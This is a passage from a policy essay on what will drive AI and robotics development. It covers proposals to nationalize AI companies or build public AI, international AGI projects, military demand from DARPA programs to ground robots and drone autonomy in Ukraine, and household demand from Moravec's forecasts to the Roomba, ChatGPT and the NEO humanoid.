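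The journalist Spencer Ackerman reached a similar conclusion from the political left. In October 2026, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He attacked a bill promoted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Many readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. A few days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he explained that he wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize them without paying the owners.

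Ackerman is not sure how powerful the technology is. He suspects that some warnings of human extinction are meant to raise share prices, and says outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something deadly or committing fraud. This is a strong argument for letting inspectors into the companies, but a weaker one for state ownership, because inspectors could find out without it.

Other supporters of nationalization appeal to democratic legitimacy. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public built AI, because developers trained their models on humanity's collective work, and should therefore own it. It adds that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should get the companies in return. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also consider what should happen if the companies fail financially, in *If the Markets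 Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They point out that the founders of both companies promised to put the public interest first, and argue that market incentives then made them behave like the corporations they had distrusted.

On this account, a takeover would follow a crash, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to follow a technical breakthrough. A crash would make the companies much cheaper to buy. It would also suggest that customers valued their products less than investors had hoped, which might make the government less eager to own the companies.

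Some on the left oppose nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers use AI to cheapen labor and concentrate power, and that a change of owner would not alter this. A public owner could choose different uses, such as improving public services, but public ownership alone would not ensure that it did. A government that wanted to cut its payroll might use AI just as other employers do.

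### The Vanderbilt case for public AI

The government could also build its own AI and leave the existing companies in private hands. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposes "public AI", in which the government would own and run some of the necessary layers, such as data centers, data and model development. It also proposes regulating private AI companies somewhat like public utilities.

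A public system would give agencies an alternative when a private supplier raised its prices, failed or refused their terms. It could also keep sensitive work under public control without the government having to seize a company. The government already takes a similar approach to weapons, running its own laboratories while also buying from private contractors.

In *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), Glenn Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, complained that most papers on the government's role come from people who see the industry from the government's side. He said their ideas are often six months out of date, which he called an eternity in AI. Being behind is a serious problem for a public developer that wants to match the best private models, because its hardware might be old by the time the government had approved and built it. It matters less for work such as processing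 benefit claims, where a slightly older model may be good enough. The Vanderbilt plan could therefore make the government less dependent on companies without giving it the lead in the most advanced AI.

Many governments are already experimenting with public AI. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a later Vanderbilt study of nine countries, which describes four approaches: creating a public option, outsourcing the work, joining networks of collaborators, and fusing state and corporate efforts. Only some of these would reduce a government's dependence on private developers.

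### A project run by several governments

Several nations could share a national project. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner wanted a similar alliance for superintelligence. Britain would bring the London-based AI developer Google DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would bring their chip industries. Other countries, including some non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses.

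In January 2026, the research organization Forethought published a series by the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues that explored the idea of an international AGI project in much more depth. Forethought had earlier suggested modeling such a project on Intelsat, a satellite organization that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The Soviet Union did not join. Member countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The United States had a majority at first, but its share fell over time.

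An AGI project on the same pattern would probably begin with the United States and other democracies that could supply money, researchers or chipmaking equipment. Their governments would oversee it through a board on which the United States had the most votes. The partners would gain a say in how the most capable models were used. The United States would gain their money and their help in keeping chips from rivals, but would have to accept some limits on its freedom of action.

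MacAskill leaves open whether such a project is desirable. According to the series, the project could become a de facto world government if AI began to improve extremely fast, and its voting rules would then matter far more than Intelsat's did. The United States has little reason to share control unless its allies can withhold something it needs, because the leading American developers are already ahead. Dubach found that cooperation between governments had instead moved toward bilateral deals.

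An agreement to stop other countries from building superintelligence would be harder to enforce than the rules on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for uranium and plutonium, but a copied model fits on a set of hard drives. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. Limits on chips could still help, since a state needs many of them to train a frontier model.

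### Talent and bureaucracy

A government can take over an office and its computers much more easily than it can make the researchers stay. The project Aschenbrenner describes would put them through extreme vetting, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. Some would resign, and many who are not American citizens might have trouble getting security clearance.

The defense-contractor model is a partial answer to the risk of losing researchers, because they would keep their employers and possibly their high salaries. Many scientists accepted harsh conditions on the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but researchers who already think AI development is too fast may not feel the same about a race with China. If AI takes over most AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, losing human researchers would matter less, but the project would need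 them until then.

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, raises a related objection about bureaucracy. He argues that bureaucracies are good at preserving existing procedures and that central control would end in a regulated monopoly. Companies would then compete for political favor more than for customers. Aschenbrenner largely accepts that governments work badly, and says he is not confident that a government project would be competent. But he argues that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would present decisions that no startup should make alone. He may be right about startups, but that doesn't make the government more competent. His stronger argument is that if a takeover is going to happen anyway, officials will handle it less badly with two years to prepare than in the middle of an emergency.

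### Legal limits

Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would conflict with the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, made this objection to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government take half the shares of the large AI companies. The objection would apply even more strongly to taking all the shares. The government could pay the owners, but buying Anthropic alone could cost more than $1 trillion, judging by its valuation.

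A president would also need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress, even during the Korean War.

The Defense Production Act may offer a way around both problems. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the president might use it to make companies accept government contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If the government reserved nearly all suitable compute for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the result would be close to nationalization. Courts might reject such a broad reading of the law, and a long lawsuit could delay a project that was meant to move fast.

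Officials may not need to go that far. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, said the administration would probably again use export controls against a company that did not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute. A few threats like this could produce a "voluntary" merger without anyone testing the government's powers in court.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises a different problem. If the United States openly began a crash program to build superintelligence, China might conclude that it would soon be at America's mercy and try to stop the program. It could start by secretly corrupting training runs through cyberattacks, and if that failed, it could attack the data centers. A giant site in the desert would be easy to see from space and hard to defend. The paper predicts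 that the great powers will deter one another from such programs by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

Supporters of a national project can reply that China would care much more about what the AI could do than about who owned it. A private company close to superintelligence would look just as threatening as a government project, and would probably have weaker defenses. This is a good reply if companies would get that far anyway. But a government project would make the military purpose explicit, and merging the developers would leave China with fewer targets to disable.

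Sabotage would also be dangerous for the attacker. A strike on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers, and might only delay the project if copies of the weights survived elsewhere. China would have to judge when the threat justified that risk, with poor information about what the project had achieved. A covert cyberattack is therefore much more plausible than a missile strike, though good security could make a cyberattack harder.

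Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits is meant to reduce the incentive to attack. This would work only if China believed that the United States would keep its promise after building superintelligence, when nobody could force it to. Inspections might help during construction, but they would give Chinese experts a close look at a project that the United States had centralized partly to keep its secrets from China.

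## The view that military demand will lead

A government can shape an industry by being its most eager customer, without taking it over. According to the military view, the army will be that customer, and civilian products will develop from what it orders.

### Why armies might buy first

Armies often buy a product for its performance long before it is cheap. In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms made, chiefly for the Minuteman missile and the Apollo spacecraft, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price had fallen to a little over $2, and private customers bought most of the output.

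A company that buys robots too early loses money. Armies risk that too, but they tend to fear falling behind a rival more, because a country that buys robots too late may lose a war. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a reason to spend more, and criticizes the Pentagon for being slow to buy new technology.

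Another argument is that military work is dangerous, so an army compares the cost of a robot with a soldier's life rather than with wages, as a warehouse owner would. In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, Benjamin Jensen, who studies future war at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of a drone defending a frontline position so that a soldier doesn't have to.

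These are good reasons for an army to want robots, but military demand will lead only if armies also buy them in large numbers and civilian products follow. Three American programs have a mixed record on both points.

### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded Shakey, returned to intelligent machines with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Japan had recently started a national program to build a new generation of computers, and the American government saw the program as a challenge to US technological dominance, according to an online history, *Strategic Computing Initiative*. DARPA tried to advance chips, computer architecture and AI software together. The defense website War on the Rocks puts the cost at more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

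Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the applications DARPA planned for three services: a "pilot's associate" to help Air Force fliers, battle management software for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army. The services had not ordered any of these. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's planners picked applications that they thought the new technology could support and that would intrigue the services. DARPA was trying to create military demand rather than respond to it.

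The DARPA program produced little. The Army's vehicle could follow a road slowly on a test site near Denver, but it had trouble when light and shadow changed, and the Army never bought it. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the agency should "surf" on the most promising technologies and did not believe AI was "the next wave". War on the Rocks describes the program's end as a collapse.

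That judgment is a little harsh, because the program improved computer hardware considerably and helped pay for DART, a planning tool that American forces used to schedule transport during the Gulf War of 1991. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of a history of the program, Jonathan Bowen pointed out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same period with almost no funding. He wondered what might have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networks instead. The comparison is awkward for believers in large military programs, although the internet that carried the Web grew out of an earlier DARPA network.

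### The driving challenges

In 2000 Congress set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA tried to speed up the work by holding races for driverless vehicles. The first, in March 2004, offered $1 million for completing a desert route of about 142 miles. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford University's team won $2 million. Carnegie Mellon won the last race, in 2007, which required vehicles to obey traffic rules on the streets of a closed air base.

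The prizes were tiny compared with the budget of Strategic Computing. DARPA also paid to stage the races and gave some teams development money, but universities and corporate sponsors covered much of the rest of the cost. The technology was still far from a product. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) reports that when the program ended, the cars could move only slowly around closed courses and still had accidents. Its author, Missy Cummings, is a robotics researcher and was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots.

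Private money took the technology much further. Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and hired engineers from the races, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon. The project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The armed forces missed their 2015 goal by a wide margin. Cummings called this paradoxical, since the Pentagon had started the effort.

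The races are therefore good evidence that a little military money can start an industry. But taxi passengers, not soldiers, became the first large group of users, and Google spent far more than DARPA to reach them.

### PackBot

Soldiers did use PackBot, a small tracked robot with a camera and flippers for climbing stairs. iRobot developed it under a 1998 DARPA contract for a machine that a soldier could carry and send ahead into danger. American troops used it to search caves in Afghanistan in 2002, and later to inspect and disable roadside bombs in Iraq. The armed forces bought thousands, although each often cost more than $100,000 with its equipment, which an army could justify if the robot kept a bomb technician out of the blast.

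PackBot therefore fits the first half of the military view well, since DARPA paid for its development and the armed forces were the first to buy it in large numbers. It fits the second half less well. In 2002 iRobot also began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, for about $200. The Roomba had to be cheap and simple enough for a household, so it was hardly a civilian version of PackBot, even if the company's engineers learned from both.

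Military orders also shrank as American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2016 iRobot sold its military business for up to $45 million to concentrate on home robots. A war can quickly create demand for robots, but manufacturers cannot count on that demand lasting.

### Robots at the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a much larger test. Russian drones now watch the area near the front so closely that ordinary vehicles can rarely bring supplies or carry out the wounded, so Ukrainian brigades send ground robots instead. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reported 31,398 missions in October, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January. The vast majority were simple supply runs, though the robots also evacuated casualties, laid mines and attacked Russian positions.

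These figures come from the Defense Ministry, and units earn points toward new equipment for each successful mission they log, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. But purchases have also risen sharply. By August, the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground robots in 2026, almost twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026).

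Buying so fast makes the robots harder to repair. BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) reports that Ukraine has about 550 models of ground robot from 270 domestic manufacturers. One officer complained that they have different motors, power connectors and even nuts and bolts. A repair team therefore cannot easily take a part from one broken robot to fix another. A factory owner would probably have waited for a standard, but a brigade can't wait because it has to get food and ammunition to the front today.

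### How much the machines decide

The number of robots at the front is a poor measure of how much AI they use. The CSIS paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". It is better to separate three degrees of autonomy.

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and decides when to fire. With assisted targeting, a person chooses the target, while software helps find it, follow it or steer the weapon toward it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target after launch without anyone's approval. A missile that flies without help to coordinates a person has chosen is not fully autonomous in this sense.

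Most of the ground robots appear to be remote-controlled. Even the Droid TW 12.7, a robot with a heavy machine gun that reportedly held off Russian troops for 45 days, is controlled by a person with a tablet. Its software assists with targeting and can pick out a soldier more than 2,000 feet away.

Many flying drones use a form of assisted targeting called target lock. The operator marks a target on the camera image, and the software keeps adjusting the drone's course to follow it. If Russian jamming cuts the radio link, the drone can still finish the attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said the systems in the field still largely keep a human in control, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

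In November 2025, a Ukrainian drone lost its link while approaching a Russian tank that a person had selected, and it guided itself the rest of the way, the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe writes in *Lethal algorithms*. She says reliable numbers are unavailable, but AI-guided drones seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. An earlier count by the CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, cited in PrometheusRoot's profile *Kateryna Bondar*, put them at about 10,000 of nearly 2 million Ukrainian drones in one year, or about 0.5 percent. The share has probably grown since then.

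The evidence for full autonomy is weaker. McAuliffe says Russia fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered V2Us found an Nvidia computer running AI software, and versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator. Those versions could not be controlled remotely, but this does not show how often the software chose targets, if it did, or how well. Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country had used a drone in Crimea that could select its own targets, but it was not in mass production. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses another report of fully autonomous drones in combat, which Ukraine disputes.

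Some cases are hard to classify. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators picked the general area, and its software selected the exact point to strike. The term "assisted targeting" would understate the software's role, since no person chose the gas station.

Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to pay for autonomy. Farmers and other civilian buyers seldom face this problem. But armies also have reasons to hold back. One expert warned in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 kilometers alone might make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term.

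Looking only at the drones may also understate the role of AI. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and directs many weapons at once. A crew could fully control its drone remotely and still be attacking a target that software at headquarters had ranked first.

### What the Pentagon wants and what Congress will pay for

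The United States is planning for a war like Ukraine's. The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which coordinates its work on drones and other unmanned systems, for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The group received $225.9 million the year before. This more than two-hundredfold difference overstates the growth in spending. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned efforts together for the first time, and that the group could take up to five years to spend the money.

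Much of it would not buy robots. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives a breakdown:

| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against other people's drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described a one-time request of roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems. He said the Pentagon would go from thousands of attack drones to hundreds of thousands, and eventually to millions. Oliverio treats this request as separate from the $53.6 billion. But MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $53.6 billion inside a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation,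 a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by a simple majority. The two figures may well refer to largely the same money, so adding them could count most of it twice.

Congress has been much less enthusiastic about this way of paying for drones. The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, summarized in *Defense, 2027*, provides $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG. The senators want more of the spending in the regular annual budget because they think steady funding works better than a single large payment.

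Neither plan had become law by mid-November. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported on November 19 that the Pentagon was still running on a stopgap budget. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense spending panel, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a headline summary in Defense Daily.

The Senate draft doesn't fit well with the claim that fear of a rival will make legislators pay for robots. The senators are plainly afraid, since they added about $92 billion to the administration's regular defense request. But they put $14 billion into the F-35, a fighter with a human pilot, more than twice what they gave to drones and counter-drone systems combined. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said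 he would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons if Congress refused the drone money. Congress might not let him do that.

Under a program that began in December 2025, the Pentagon plans to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. It is trying to pay something closer to consumer prices, whereas armies have traditionally paid high prices to get better performance early.

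### The reversal that Cummings described

Cummings argued in 2017 that armies would end up buying technology made by civilian firms, because those firms were now spending more and attracting the best engineers. This reversed the earlier pattern, in which defense money produced new technology and civilian firms adapted it.

She compared research and development spending in three industries from 2014 to 2016. Aerospace and defense companies spent about 15 percent as much as information and communication companies worldwide, and about a third as much as carmakers. These totals cover everything from phones to airliners, so they are a rough guide to spending on autonomy. She thought the gap in autonomy spending might be even wider, because very little of the defense money went to autonomous systems.

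Roboticists moved to commercial companies, which had more money. In 2015 Uber hired 40 of them from one Carnegie Mellon research center. Google bought Boston Dynamics, then the leading American developer of military research robots, and did not renew the military contracts of the robotics companies it acquired. Cummings feared that armies would fall so far behind that they would have to lease AI from Google, Amazon or Facebook, and that military suppliers would lack the skill to test autonomous weapons properly.

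She also blamed military culture. The Navy developed the X-47 as an autonomous fighter and bomber but then planned to use it for refueling other aircraft. Flying an F-22 fighter cost $68,362 an hour, compared with $3,679 for a Predator drone, which could do most of the same jobs apart from air combat. She wrote that many officers accepted drones only in supporting roles, because drones threatened the most prestigious work.

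Some of her forecasts were too optimistic about industry. In 2017, she thought that companies were about to sell driverless cars around the world. One of her examples was General Motors' purchase of the start-up Cruise for more than $1 billion, but GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

On AI models, however, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 strongly supports her. Besides the developers that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, Meta had signed a deal with the Defense Department by that year, according to Altiorem's summary of a Chatham House report. Google, which was avoiding such work when Cummings wrote, was among the July winners. The armed forces are buying access to models that companies developed mainly for civilian customers, and the Pentagon and Anthropic have since fought over the terms. The $350 billion package includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.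 If Congress approved it, the Pentagon would depend less on rented computers, but the package would not by itself give it a frontier model of its own.

Even the drones used in Ukraine draw heavily on civilian industry. The armies are large customers for drones, but they did not lead the technology's early development. In the first years of the war, soldiers on both sides flew consumer quadcopters and attached explosives to drones based on hobbyists' racing models. The Hornet, a newer attack drone, connects to its operator through a SpaceX Starlink terminal.

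Her argument is weaker on investment. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure* (2026), which Altiorem summarizes, describes defense as a growing source of money for AI. The European Union spent about €381 billion on defense in 2025, nearly double what it spent a decade earlier, and venture-backed investment rose by around 80 percent in a year. Most of the €381 billion has nothing to do with AI, but an engineer who wants to build autonomous machines now has many more defense start-ups to choose from than in 2017.

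### Where armies still lead

Armies are ahead in machines that have to work while an enemy tries to destroy or jam them. Some Ukrainian drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite maps. Armies also have data that civilian firms cannot easily collect. The makers of the Droid TW 12.7 trained its targeting software on a large amount of real combat footage.

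Armies also tolerate losses that would ruin a civilian business. A delivery company could not keep sending robots down a road where many never came back, but for a brigade the trip is worthwhile if the alternative is sending a driver. This lets armies use unreliable machines in large numbers and improve them quickly. But a successful military robot may be far too unreliable for a hospital or a street full of pedestrians.

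Military orders for ground robots are still modest by industrial standards. Factories around the world installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, while Ukraine's contracts for the first eight months of 2026 covered about 22,000 ground robots. The comparison is rough because robot arms and tracked carts do different jobs, and Ukraine is only one country. Flying drones are far more numerous, and the two sides in the war have used millions of them.

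Some of this technology could reach civilian users. A robot that can carry ammunition across mud and shell craters could probably carry tools across a building site or hoses toward a forest fire. But civilian buyers would want spare parts, a warranty and a manufacturer that will still exist in five years. Few of Ukraine's 270 manufacturers can promise that while the war continues, and many may lose their main customer when it ends.

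## The view that household demand will lead

People who expect household demand to lead see the home as the decisive market for robots. The world has about two billion households, and their demand for housework is steadier than demand for weapons because people need clean floors and clothes even in wartime. A carmaker might buy a few hundred robots, but a useful household robot priced like a refrigerator could sell tens of millions of units a year. Those sales would make motors, sensors and batteries cheaper, and the profits would fund more capable robots.

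### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, who built mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University, developed this view in the 1990s. His 1999 *Rise of the Robots* describes the commercial steps. His laboratory would first make a "navigation head", a basketball-sized unit with cameras to let existing factory carts and floor cleaners find their own way. The income and experience would then lead to home products costing about $1,000, starting with a small vacuum cleaner that learned its way around the house.

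Moravec thought such vacuum cleaners could open "a true mass market for robots". Competitors would invest and add arms for dusting and picking things up, and larger machines with several functions would follow. Eventually someone would build a person-sized "universal robot" that could run a program for almost any simple chore. Firms would buy robots first, and DARPA was paying for Moravec's prototype, but only households would buy enough robots to sustain the investment and improvement.

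Moravec expected four generations of universal robot, each needing much more computing power than the last. He based his estimate of the power needed on the retina, which detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second. A computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's processing circuitry, so matching it would take about 75 million MIPS, which Moravec rounded up to 100 million. The dates in the table come from an earlier version in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991).

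| Generation | Computing power (1999 estimate) | What the robot could do | Dates (1991 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 MIPS, like a lizard | Follow a fixed program for a simple chore | 2000–2010 |
| Second | 100,000 MIPS, like a mouse | Learn from success and failure | 2010–2020 |
| Third | 5 million MIPS, like a monkey | Rehearse a task in simulation first | 2020–2030 |
| Fourth | 100 million MIPS, like a human | Reason and generalize | 2030–2040 |

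Moravec imagined a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a small kitchen. A first-generation robot would keep banging it until someone fixed the program. The second generation would gradually switch to the other hand, and the third would discover the problem in simulation before it started cooking.

He soon began to push his dates back. In 1999 he thought the first universal robots might arrive by 2010. By 2003 he had moved that date to 2020 and put the second generation up to 30 years away. Even 2020 was too early, since nobody has yet built a robot that can do almost any simple chore.

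Moravec thought a human brain required roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second. A single AI chip can now carry out more than that, so slow computers are not the explanation. He had written that if he was wrong, people would find skills that robots still lacked when they had enough computing power. He may have underestimated how hard it is to acquire skills such as seeing and grasping, which took animals hundreds of millions of years of evolution. His estimate covered only running a brain that already has them.

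The abilities have also arrived in a different order than Moravec predicted. Today's robots learn from examples and practice in simulation, as he expected of his second and third generations, but they can't reliably do the chores he expected the first to do. He foresaw part of this in 1991, when he wrote that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, and that people fail to notice because every human can see and move.

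### Gates and the personal computer

In *A Robot in Every Home*, Bill Gates (2007), then chairman of Microsoft, made a similar prediction from the history of the computer industry. He compared factory robots to the mainframe computers of the 1970s, and robot toys and vacuum cleaners to the first computer products for hobbyists. He thought robotics lacked common software like Microsoft's version of the BASIC programming language, which had let people run the same program on different computers. Robot designers usually had to start from scratch.

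Microsoft therefore developed Robotics Studio, a set of tools that addressed timing, among other problems. A conventional program reads all the sensors, works out what to do and then commands the motors, so a robot could fall down the stairs while its program was still processing old readings. Robotics Studio let designers handle each sensor separately, so a warning about the stairs could stop the motors at once.

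Gates quoted several forecasts that can now be checked. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. The Japanese Robot Association expected the personal robot industry to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. To reach that figure, the roughly 34 million consumer robots counted that year would have had to cost an average of almost $1,500 each, but many robot vacuum cleaners sell for a few hundred dollars.

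Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014. Researchers and many companies adopted a free alternative, the Robot Operating System, which gave the field widely shared software, but no general-purpose home robot followed. Gates was right that most home robots would be specialized and look nothing like people.

The comparison with computers has a deeper weakness, because a robot often needs new hardware to do a new task. A personal computer was a general machine from the start, and its owner could switch from typing letters to keeping accounts by loading another program. A robot vacuum cleaner can't unload a dishwasher without an arm, whatever program it runs, and the manufacturer has to pay for that arm in every unit it builds.

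### What happened to the Roomba

The Roomba is the best test of Moravec's forecast, because it was the product he had described. iRobot, which also made the PackBot for the army, released it in September 2002. A year later, Moravec (2003) noted in *Robots, After All* that the $200 machine seemed to be gaining acceptance. The Roomba had arrived before his navigation head did, at a fifth of the price he had expected.

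The early Roomba was also much simpler. It had no map. It spiraled outward, followed walls and turned away when it bumped into something, and it cleaned the room by crossing the same floor many times. This worked because a missed patch does no harm and the robot can clean it the next day.

iRobot went on to sell more than 50 million home robots, by its own count, but the next steps did not follow. A robot that picks up socks needs a hand, and software that can tell a sock from a sleeping kitten. Those would have raised the price far above what people paid for a clean floor. iRobot and its rivals put most of their effort into better floor cleaning, with maps, mops and docks that empty the dustbin. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with a small arm that could lift a sock, for about $2,600. Moravec's second step was therefore possible, but it took more than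 twenty years and the result was a luxury.

Competition did not help iRobot in the way he had predicted. Chinese companies sold vacuum cleaners with better navigation, often at lower prices, and iRobot's revenue fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy the company for $1.7 billion but gave up in January 2024 after European regulators objected. American tariffs then raised the cost of the robots iRobot imported from Vietnam. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. The next month, Picea, the Chinese firm that made its robots and held its debt, took it over, and the shareholders got nothing.

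The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, published in September 2026, reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, up 37 percent. Consumers bought more than fifty times as many robots as factories installed that year, though an industrial robot arm costs far more than a robot vacuum cleaner.

A rise of 37 percent implies a 2024 figure of about 25 million, but the International Federation of Robotics' release from the previous year, *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom*, gave close to 20 million. Comparing the two reports' totals would suggest growth of about 70 percent. The federation surveys a different sample of manufacturers each year (238 for the latest report) and strongly discourages comparisons between reports.

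Households are thus already the largest buyers of robots by number. So far, their purchases have paid mainly for better vacuum cleaners.

### ChatGPT reached the public first

The household view has been much more accurate in software. OpenAI had sold businesses access to its language models since 2020, but most people first heard of them when it released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months later, and OpenAI counted 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and 800 million that October. Businesses adopted AI more slowly. Nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, only about 4 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. In October 2026, when asked a broader question about AI use, about a quarter said they used it.

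The best evidence on what these people do with it comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave the team access to its records. They took a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. Language models labeled each message by topic and by whether it was probably for work, and no researcher read the messages. The team tested the labels against human judgments on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

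The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later. Work use also grew, but more slowly. Nearly 80 percent of conversations were about practical guidance, looking for information or writing. Only about 4 percent of messages were about programming, whereas engineering teams account for most of the business spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

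The study covers only consumer accounts, so it understates work use by leaving out ChatGPT's business plans and the programs that companies build on OpenAI's models. It is still strong evidence that private individuals were the first large group of users. Their enthusiasm pushed Google and other companies to release chatbots too. Most of these users pay nothing, so they have influenced what developers offer more than they have funded it.

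ChatGPT could spread so quickly because people already owned the hardware. Anyone with a phone could try it in a minute and stop using it at no cost. A household that wants to try a humanoid robot has to spend thousands of dollars and make room for the machine.

### Humanoids for the home in 2026

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). It is 5 feet 6 inches tall, has a soft body and runs for four hours on a charge.

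1X began taking orders in October 2025. It has since started production in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, as heise online reported in *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. According to a company release on ohsem.me, robots coming off the line would go to 1X's laboratory and internal home testing. Subscribers will wait longer than buyers, and 1X plans to expand outside the United States from 2027.

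At first NEO will do only basic chores by itself. In 1X's videos it carries a cup to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away. 1X had not said which functions would work without help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. For a job NEO does not know, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and controls it with a virtual reality headset.

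*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes an early press test of the NEO robot in which a person controlled every movement. NEO still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. This suggests that better AI alone would not make it quick at housework, because human intelligence was already directing it.

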